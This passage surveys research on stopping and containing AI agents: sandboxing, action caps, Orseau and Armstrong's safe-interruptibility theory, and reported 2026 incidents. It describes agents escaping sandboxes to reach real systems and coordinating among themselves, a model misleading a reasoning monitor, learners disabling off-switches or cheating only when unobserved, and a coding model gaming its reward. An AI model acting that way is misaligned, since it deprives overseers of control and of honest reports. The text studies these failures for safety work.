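Open computing also makes a limit on the number of actions less effective, because "run this program" can count as one action even if the program sends a million messages. Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other services, but not internal reasoning. A bakery agent's program would then use up the agent's allowance as it contacted suppliers. Osogami also considers an agent unfit for release if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. Applied strictly, this standard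 would exclude most agents that write and run code on an open machine.

When several agents work together, the rule counts their joint actions, which form a branching network instead of a single sequence. A central controller can keep that count, or the agents can report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that start to cooperate by chance.

### A sandbox for each agent

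Tomašev and colleagues propose a closed economy of agents, separate from the open internet, in which each agent would also have its own sandbox. An agent would have to pass safety checks in its sandbox before it could deal with the others. Further barriers would divide the economy into sections. For example, an agent that runs code could contact one that retrieves data only through a slow, monitored gateway. This would make a single failure less likely to spread.

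Nested sandboxes make stopping more complicated because agents delegate work to other agents. Suppose the bakery's agent starts a forecasting job and asks a second agent to compare flour prices, and the second agent starts three searches. Shutting down the first agent leaves the rest running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every process that an agent starts or hands to another agent, so that an authorised overseer can stop them all. They also want a safe way to resume the work if the stop proves unnecessary.

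Some stops would be automatic. A sudden jump in transactions, or in the number of agents created by other agents, could trigger a slowdown of the agents involved and then, if necessary, a pause in all non-essential activity. These stops depend on complete tracking. The operator of a sandbox controls its machines and can require every new process to register, but an agent that gets outside can start processes that no register covers. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that strict containment of an individual agent is fully achievable, which is one reason they want several layers of protection.

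### Failures of isolation in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were meant to stay inside a test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran its models' code on isolated virtual computers to limit what the code could do and whether it could affect the outside world. In these tests, the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another, though they could install software from a shared internal service. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents got around both restrictions.

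METR and Redwood Research, an AI control research group, investigated independently. They found that the agents had exchanged roughly 70,000 messages, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI publishes a 37-page report on the AI agents*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

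Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on July 16. That day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident.

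Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant the May incident was. They repaired the affected service and let the tests resume, and by July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

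A cap on autonomous actions would have ended many of the agents' attempts at tasks that seemed impossible sooner. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning accounted for most of the incident, and that they rarely gave up on such tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. But the agents also left notes that let others continue their work, so a separate count for each agent would have missed much of what the group was doing. Nobody had planned this cooperation, and Osogami has no solution for unplanned cooperation.

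OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. The company now requires this monitoring for tests in which its more capable models use tools, and is building more isolated sandboxes.

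OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. An outside partner had built all the test environments. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, so they did not have to defeat a barrier as OpenAI's agents had.

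Anthropic discovered all four incidents afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs but missed the January case, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe. Each run involved a single copy of a model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

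In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reviews such reasoning after a run, and it missed the incident because the model's account misled it. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

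Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That supports restricting access, provided somebody checks that the restriction works instead of relying on a sentence in the model's instructions. Such a check would not have prevented another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's security tests, where testers had deliberately given it internet access.

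## Can a learning agent be interrupted without learning to avoid it?

Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learns to stay indoors because people switch it off and carry it back inside when it rains. Its only evidence is that going outside often brings no reward, which would also happen if the door kept jamming. Its designer wants it to learn only about its task, which includes doors but not people's interventions.

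Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as temporarily taking over the robot's behaviour, as if the robot had decided to stop, rather than as altering what it observes.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I(h), determines whether to call for an interruption after the history h, everything the agent has done and observed so far. For a stop button, I(h) is 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. The interruption policy, π_INT, is what the agent follows during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The third part, θ, is the probability that the agent obeys the call.

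Let π(a | h) be the probability that an agent with policy π chooses action a after history h. The interruptible version of that policy is

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h).

If someone presses the button and θ is 0.9, the robot follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and carries on as before with probability 0.1.

The proof requires the robot to have some chance of ignoring the button, because if people always stopped it at the door, it would never find out what fetching boxes is worth. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards it. For example, the proof allows θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a positive constant no larger than 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of calls at the millionth step. With c = 0.1 it would ignore about 0.7%, but it would also explore more slowly. Whether the robot obeys is decided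 afresh at each step, so holding the button down would usually stop it within a step or two. That may be good enough in a warehouse, but few people would accept it for a machine whose next action could be catastrophic.

### What "safely interruptible" means

In the long run, a safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

In symbols, let h(t) be the history up to step t, including all the interruptions. Let V*(h(t)) be the expected discounted reward from then on under the best possible policy, and let V^π(h(t)) be the same quantity under the agent's own policy, π, both without further interruptions. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a schedule for θ that rises to 1 and makes

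V*(h(t)) − V^π(h(t)) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Both values start from the same history, so the definition does not count the reward the agent lost to past interruptions. It depends only on whether those interruptions have distorted what the agent would do next.

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show how an agent can fail this test. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, action a gives 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take action b, which gives 0. The discount γ is 0.5, so each reward counts half as much as the one before.

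Without interruptions, the agent should always take action a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If an interruption takes effect on half of the visits to state 2, the first step still gives a reward of 1, but the second gives 0.5 on average. Even if every later step gave 1, the total would be 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, and further interruptions make the true value lower. Staying in state 1 and always taking action b is worth more, at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

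An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore always takes action b, so it never enters state 2 and nobody interrupts it. Its policy remains 0.2 worse than the best uninterrupted policy no matter how long it learns, so it is not safely interruptible. Yet it is doing what designers normally want from reinforcement learning, collecting as much reward as the real situation allows.

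### Q-learning, Sarsa and the repair

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms that respond differently to interruptions. Both keep a table of estimates, where Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After each step, the agent has received a reward r and reached a new state s′. It then moves its estimate a little way towards a target:

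Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·target

The learning rate α sets the size of the move. The algorithms differ only in which next action a′ they use to compute the target.

| Algorithm | Target | Next action a′ in the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) | The action with the highest estimate |
| Sarsa | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) | The action the agent really takes next, even if an interruption forces it |
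| Safe Sarsa | r + γ·Q(s′, a′) | An action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forces a different one |

In the two-state example, suppose the agent already has the right estimates for a world without interruptions. Action a is worth 2 in either state. Action b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 in state 1 and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 in state 2. The agent takes action a in state 1, earns 1 and arrives in state 2, where an interruption forces it to take action b.

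Q-learning's target for the first move is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimate does not change. Sarsa uses the forced action, which gives a target of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions take effect on half of the visits, Sarsa's targets average 1.75. That is less than the estimate of 1.9 for action b, so the agent starts to prefer staying in state 1. Safe Sarsa uses the action that the agent's own policy would have taken in state 2. This is nearly always action a, so the target is nearly always 2.

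A Q-learning agent still learns from the forced step that action b gives no reward in state 2, which is true whoever chose the action. But the agent has to record the action it performed, not the one it intended, or it would learn that action a gives no reward.

### What the proof assumes

For these algorithms, Orseau and Armstrong assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from every other. They also assume that rewards have fixed upper and lower limits and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its random exploration gradually fades.

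The assumption that every state stays reachable rules out irreversible mistakes. A robot that drives into a river can't return to the warehouse and try something else. So the guarantee covers worlds in which nothing is ever lost for good, while the case for interrupting dangerous AI rests on harm that nobody can undo. (Orseau and Armstrong's theorem for general environments drops this assumption, but for an agent that no real computer could run.)

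The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it gives no bound on how long a robot might keep avoiding its button. A table with an entry for every state is practical for a small grid but not for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice.

### Why deleting the interruptions can backfire

The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which deleting every episode where someone interrupted the agent creates a new bias. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1/2 and a gamble worth 1/3 on average (ignoring the discount, which affects both equally). The gamble's good outcome is worth 2/3. Whenever the gamble turns out badly, a person interrupts, and the designer deletes the episode. Only good outcomes remain in the records, so the gamble appears to be worth 2/3. The agent now prefers the gamble, which makes interruptions more likely.

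Cursor ran into a similar problem with Composer, a coding model that it retrains on real users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The model has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as negative. Nobody had interrupted Composer, but a model can learn to cause interruptions in the same way if they remove episodes from its training data.

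### Tests in small worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a simple test of whether an agent will disable its off-switch. The agent moves around a small grid, losing one point per step and earning 50 for reaching a goal. The path to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted. If interrupted, it is held in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but the agent must take a detour to reach it.

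Two neural-network agents trained for a million steps each. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not use the button. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press it. These results matched the theory, but Rainbow's depended on a small code change. When an interruption replaced the move it had chosen, Rainbow had to learn from the move it actually made.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) repeated this test and added two others in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. One of the added tests is also from Leike and colleagues, but they ran it on a smaller grid. On its way to the goal, the agent can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

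The other is a test of oversight. The agent can do a task in a simulation or for real, and because of a flaw in the reward function, cheating earns one point more than doing the task properly. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses three points.

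| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Oversight test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in the real task, and the supervisor stops it |
| Virtual Sarsa (the same repair as Safe Sarsa) | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in the real task, and the supervisor stops it |
| Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Would behave well in the simulation, but cheats in the real task |

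Evolution strategies try random variations of a whole policy and shift towards those that earn more reward. In the oversight test, they found the policy with the highest reward, which was to look honest when the supervisor checked and cheat afterwards. Each algorithm behaved consistently across its 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's open cheating is preferable, even though it earns less, because it shows the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward.

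The whisky test shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions. Q-learning treats a random move after a drink like any other forced action, so it doesn't learn that drinking makes the goal harder to reach. A robot trained this way might also fail to avoid damage to its motors. A designer can sometimes get the agent to avoid the whisky but not the off-switch, by presenting drunkenness to it as a fact about the world and the off-switch as an override of its actions. But the designer then has to sort every kind of disturbance into one of these two categories in advance.

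How an agent responds to interruptions depends on the quantity its algorithm ends up maximising. A method that searches for whichever policy earns the most reward will take interruptions into account, and may learn to avoid them or to fool the person responsible for them. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference between their agents to whether an algorithm learns "off-policy", like Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, or "on-policy", like Sarsa, which learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction is not the deciding factor, since Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

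### When several agents learn together

A group of agents may not be safely interruptible even if each agent would be on its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn reward for travelling fast and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is right behind him because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, which deters Adam from braking even though his brake still works.

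The original definition is hard to apply here, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other is learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions. The agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every state, and the probability of interruption must not affect what an agent learns from a given situation and action.

They prove that agents using Q-learning meet these conditions if each one can see what all the others did. Agents that see only their own actions can fail to meet them. In the example that proves this, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. The more often this happens, the less often choosing 0 earns the first agent a point, and it cannot tell why.

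The fix is to signal every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and to leave those steps out of the learning. This avoids the bias in the gambling example because it removes only steps with forced actions, and whether a step is interrupted does not depend on how it turns out. A company could easily provide this signal for agents it trains together, but it would be much harder to arrange when agents from different companies meet on the open internet.

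### A simulated world behind the button

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the robot's software switches the agent to a simulation of its surroundings, where it keeps working and earning reward while a person can steer the real robot to safety.

Returning control is harder, because the real robot may now be far from its work, and the agent would lose reward on the trip back. The method therefore makes a copy of the agent. The copy, which cannot learn, drives the real robot back while the original stays in the simulation. Once the robot reaches a spot that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, the original takes over again.

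Riedl and Harrison tested this on a grid where a Q-learning agent earned 10 points for every step it spent in one cell and lost a point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person regularly pressed a button that moved the agent out of that cell. With an ordinary button, the agent learned to disable it and scored 9,945, close to the 9,967 it could earn without interruptions. When the button also switched the agent to a simulation where it kept earning points, the agent left the button alone and recorded the full 9,967, even though the real robot had spent 263 steps away from the cell.

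Orseau and Armstrong had proved Q-learning safely interruptible, but only when the designer sets up interruptions in the way the theory requires. This Q-learning agent probably disabled the button because being moved counted as an event in its environment, as it did for the warehouse robot in the rain, rather than as its own action.

Returning control gradually also mattered. When Riedl and Harrison gave the agent control of the real robot all at once, it still left the button alone in the original grid. But when they moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the agent disabled the button every time. The full method, which returns control gradually, passed this test too.

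They offer no proof that the method always works, and it fails if the agent can inspect or change the software that switches its inputs. It also needs a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality, which is easy to build for a grid but probably impossible for an agent that deals with people and websites. Another danger is that agents used to such switches may mistake reality for a simulation. In one of the 2026 security incidents, a Claude model attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation.

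### Does any of this carry over to language models?

If developers freeze a language model's weights before release, later interruptions cannot change them. The problem arises during training, and again when a company trains the next version on records of how people used the last one.

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. One popular version, PPO, limits how far each update can go. Within those limits, it is roughly the same as ordinary policy gradient, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues class policy gradient, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, but say a simple change can sometimes fix such methods.

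In its basic form, a policy-gradient method changes the weights after each step t in proportion to

G(t) × ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t)),

where G(t) is the total discounted reward from that step on. The second factor is the direction in which to change the weights to make the chosen action more likely. Actions followed by a lot of reward therefore become more likely than actions followed by little.

One option is to skip the learning update on every interrupted step. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that this happens automatically if the override is treated as part of the agent's behaviour, because the forced action does not depend on the agent's weights and so its gradient is zero. A drawback is that the agent gets no training in the situations where people most often step in.

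Skipping those steps does not remove the incentive to avoid them. In the two-state example, the interruption happens in state 2, but the decision that matters comes one step earlier, in state 1. Nobody interrupts that step, so the method still learns from it, and the G(t) for that step is lower because of the reward lost afterwards. Always taking action a earns less than 1.75 on average, while always taking action b earns 1.8, so the policy moves towards action b.

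A fix modelled on Safe Sarsa should work in a world this small. Many policy-gradient methods also train a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. If the critic learned only from steps on which the agent acted freely, it would value state 2 at 2, and the method could use that estimate instead of the actual rewards. But PPO usually combines the critic's estimate with actual rewards from many later steps, so the interruption would again affect what the agent learns. Language models often receive a single score for a complete answer, so there may be no good estimate of what an interrupted answer would have earned. None of the later studies discussed here proves that a policy-gradient method for large neural networks is safely interruptible.

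Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a fairly close case in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. They trained simulated drones that a pilot or safety system sometimes overrides, using PPO with Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme. They skipped the policy update on overridden steps but still trained the critic on those steps, so by the reasoning above some incentive to avoid overrides could remain. However, the overrides came at random times during training, which gave the drones little opportunity to avoid them.

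Their main finding was that collisions became more likely once the drone regained control after an interruption. The drone's network has a memory, which keeps updating while someone else is flying. A redesigned network that received a signal about overrides had 74% fewer of these collisions than the standard one. A language-model agent that resumes work after a pause may have a similar problem, since files may have changed in the meantime and nothing in its context may explain why.

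The nearest thing to an interruption in ordinary language-model training is the length limit, which cuts off any answer that runs too long. Developers usually penalise cut-off answers, but this could punish sound reasoning merely for its length. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports two alternatives: leaving cut-off answers out of the update, and using a penalty that grows with the excess length. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a decision to keep the usual penalty, which made the model's answers more concise.

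*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that the more cut-off answers the developers left out of training, the faster answers grew towards the length limit. This resembles the bias from deleting interrupted episodes, because a model that isn't penalized for reaching the limit has no incentive to avoid it. The comparison is loose, because a length limit is fixed in advance and a person's decision to stop a model is not.

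Some researchers want a system to learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, so the agent can learn nothing about its task from an interruption. If the reward is unknown or wrong, a person's decision to hit the emergency stop is evidence that the robot was doing something bad. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that learn by treating each stop as a penalty.

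Pronovost and colleagues show that learning from interruptions can go wrong when the stops give a robot little information about what to do instead. In one test, a supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. With one existing method, the lander learned to avoid the stops by never landing. The researchers got better results by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already contained some knowledge of how to land.

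Composer learned something similar from its users. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

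## Does the result hold in every computable environment?

The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa hold only where no mistake is permanent and the agent can keep returning to every state. A robot in a real city cannot rely on either condition. Orseau and Armstrong therefore asked whether an agent could be safely interruptible in every computable environment. They proved that one can if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same history and action always produce the same response, but no real computer could run the agent in their proof.

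The theory still compares an agent only with the best policy from its present position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) acknowledge in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that an agent which leads itself into a "hell" state with no way out counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy would do better there.

### AIXI and the problem of exploring too little

The best-known ideal learner for computable environments is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in a 2005 book. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives it a starting weight that halves for every extra bit in the program describing it, so simpler environments count for more. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses. No computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never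 finish.

Orseau and Armstrong set AIXI aside because it can stop exploring too early, even without interruptions. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One lever always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent initially considers it 50% likely that the second lever will always give 0. The discount γ is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

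At first, trying the second lever once is worth 0.5875, which beats the 0.5 from always using the first. But if the second lever fails at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it will ever yield a reward at about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent uses the first lever forever, even if the second starts to yield rewards at step 200. This is a reasonable way to handle the risk, but it means AIXI isn't guaranteed to approach the best policy in every computable world.

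### An agent that keeps exploring

Orseau and Armstrong turned instead to an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed. The agent has a fixed, ordered list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step it finds the first environment on the list that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that environment. Now and then it acts at random for about log t steps in a row, where t is the number of steps so far.

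The original agent starts such a burst with probability 1/t, which gives about 14 bursts in the first million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raised the probability to roughly 1/(2√t), which gives about 1,000 bursts over the same period and would still take up less than 1.5% of the agent's time. They also kept the agent from changing its world-model between bursts, which simplified the proof.

Interruptions work as they do for Q-learning, and the agent's history records each forced action as the agent's own. The world responds to a forced action just as it would if the agent had chosen it, so an interruption is never evidence against the true model of the environment. The agent also doesn't plan around future interruptions, because θ is part of the agent and appears in none of its world-models.

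Under the theorem, this agent is safely interruptible in a weak sense in all deterministic computable environments if θ = 1 − 1/log(t+1). For Q-learning, the gap between the agent's policy and the best uninterrupted one shrinks to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality, the standard used here, requires only that the average of that gap over all steps so far shrink to zero. The agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time it spends on them shrinks to zero.

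### The two halves of the proof

The agent never returns to an environment that its history has contradicted, and it never moves past the true environment, because that environment always fits the history. So after some finite time it settles permanently on one world-model. That model may be wrong, but only about things the agent never observes.

One half of the proof shows that the final model is good enough to act on. Suppose its best policy kept earning noticeably less than the best policy for the true world. Then, again and again, there would be some run of τ actions that exposed the model by producing an observation it gets wrong. At step k, three things have to happen for the agent to make those moves:

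- A random burst starts, with probability about 1/(2√k).
- The agent acts freely for τ steps in a row. Even if someone holds the button down throughout, this has a probability of about (1/log k)^τ.
- The agent happens to choose the right actions, with probability 1/A^τ if it has A actions to choose from.

The product of these probabilities shrinks slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. The agent will therefore, with probability 1, eventually make the revealing moves and discard the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

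The other half shows that the agent follows the final model's policy nearly all the time. The bursts grow longer, but they become rare enough that the share of steps in or shortly before a burst falls to zero. Bursts further in the future hardly affect the agent's expected reward because future rewards are discounted.

"Sooner or later" can mean after a very long time. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and needs to take a particular sequence of three. While someone holds the button down, the chance that a suitable burst starts at the millionth step is about 1 in 40 million. If the agent needs a sequence of ten, the chance is less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

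### What the schedule means for the person at the button

As with Q-learning, the agent still ignores a pressed button about 7% of the time after a million steps and about 5% after a billion (using natural logarithms). An agent that acts ten times a second would take a little over a day to reach a million steps and about three years to reach a billion. Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often because, with the original exploration rate, θ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t) (last column), which they called "unsatisfyingly slow".

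| Steps so far | Chance that the agent ignores the button | The same chance with the original exploration rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 14% | 52% |
| 1 million | 7% | 38% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 33% |
| 1 trillion | 4% | 30% |

To get below 1%, the agent would need about 3 × 10⁴³ steps.

Holding the button down soon stops the agent but doesn't keep it stopped, because the agent may ignore the button at any step. If someone holds the button down for 100 steps after the agent has had a million steps of experience, the agent will follow its own policy in about seven of them. The chance that it stays stopped for all 100 is less than 1 in 1,000.

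### Stopping at any moment, or a guarantee about learning

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for people to be able to stop an agent "at any point". The theorem can't guarantee this, because it depends on the agent sometimes ignoring the button. If the warehouse robot always obeyed and people always stopped it at the door, everything it observed would fit a world-model in which there is nothing of value outside, and the robot might keep that model forever.

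The schedule may be more cautious than most uses require. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use a similar schedule for groups of agents, point out that it accounts for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. They think θ could rise faster in practice. If people press the button only occasionally, and not always in the same situations, the agent can explore the rest of the time. But the definition of safe interruptibility covers every pattern of interruptions, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

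A hard power cut avoids this problem because it works outside the agent and involves no θ. As long as the switch works, the machine stops every time. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe installing a kill switch as "no technical challenge". But the theorem guarantees nothing about what an agent learns from power cuts. If the machine restarts and keeps learning, it may learn that it loses time and reward whenever it is near a certain person, just as the warehouse robot lost reward when it rained.

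A designer could use the theory's interruptions for routine corrections and the power cut for emergencies. The guarantee would then cover only the routine corrections. This seems the right arrangement for a dangerous system, since a failed stop matters more than a distorted policy.

### Random worlds and real computers

The proof doesn't extend directly to worlds with real randomness. If the agent observes an endless series of fair coin flips, every deterministic model will eventually predict one of them wrongly, so the agent will never settle on a model.

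Researchers have since found learners that do well in random environments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) analyses an agent that picks a world-model at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then picks again. The expected gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the gap itself need not. Cohen and colleagues describe another agent, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. Its gap does shrink to zero in random computable environments if it discounts rewards in the usual way.

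These results assume that the agent carries out its own choices, and none of the papers proves that its agent is safely interruptible. Inq might tolerate interruptions well, because an interrupted burst leaves it with something still to learn and so a reason to try again, but someone would have to prove this.

A more recent agent, AIQI, looks less promising. It predicts its future reward directly from its own experience, without building a world-model. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that it comes arbitrarily close to the best policy in random environments, provided its hypotheses include the true effects of its own behaviour. But AIQI learns on-policy, like Sarsa, and they show that this guarantee may fail when another policy chooses the actions, as an interruption policy does.

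Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent that a computer can run is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable worlds. For any such agent, one can write a world that runs the agent's program to compute its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent never gets any reward, while a different policy could get 1 at every step. They left open whether a computer with a source of true randomness could avoid this, but thought it unlikely.

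Lattimore and Hutter note that a computer with random numbers could run their agent if the list of environments were narrowed to those a program can enumerate, such as certain worlds with finitely many states. Their guarantee also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. It holds for the usual discount, under which each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. But they showed that no weakly optimal agent, computable or not, exists for one discount under which an agent looks further ahead as it ages. So a proof about short-sighted agents would not automatically cover agents that plan further and further ahead.

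### Harm on the way to the limit

An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable world has to keep trying actions that look bad, because one of them might turn out well. Cohen and colleagues studied worlds that offer no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. They proved that an agent that meets the stricter standard in such a world will, with probability 1, either cause any given event, such as its own destruction, or reach a point after which it has no recurring chance of causing it. They proved a slightly weaker result for agents that meet only the average standard.

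They argue that if the agent tried something only a finite number of times, it would be ignoring a possible world in which one more try brings maximum reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter's agent is a clear example, because its bursts of random actions will eventually include every short sequence of actions that it keeps having the chance to perform.

The theorem's proof requires that the button fail to stop the agent for several steps in a row, infinitely often, so that the agent can discover its mistakes. If some short sequence of actions would be catastrophic and stays available, the same calculation implies that the agent will eventually carry it out, even if someone presses the button at every step. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to limit irreversible harm.

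Cohen and colleagues instead propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, who could be a person. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea for random environments. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes a large loss, −L, is also possible. With experience, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour is safe. Anything new could still bring the loss, which lowers the agent's predicted value. If that value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

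The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, to learn from what the mentor does. At step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), which is 1% at the millionth step. With γ = 0.9, the mentor would then stay in charge for about 23 steps, so a mentor would still be in control roughly a fifth of the time. That share falls slowly towards zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two results that bear on gaps in the 2016 theorem. The first limits how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor within any finite number of steps. The second, on irreversible harm, is that if a program of K bits can recognise a catastrophic event, and L is at least a fixed constant times 2^K, the agent's own policy will never cause that event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in that program doubles the required L, and a larger L makes the agent more timid.

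The agent is still uncomputable, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The safety result also relies on mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves. This protection differs from safe interruptibility because the agent hands over control when its own prediction falls, not when a person presses a button. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

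### Interruptions announced in advance

Orseau and Armstrong's last open question is about interruptions that a robot can foresee, either because people switch it off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night or because they warn it shortly before stopping it. The robot should prepare for the interruption without resisting it, for example by putting down its boxes instead of setting out across the yard at 1:59. A safely interruptible robot would set out, because it acts as if no interruption were coming. Orseau and Armstrong thought this case "may require a completely different solution".

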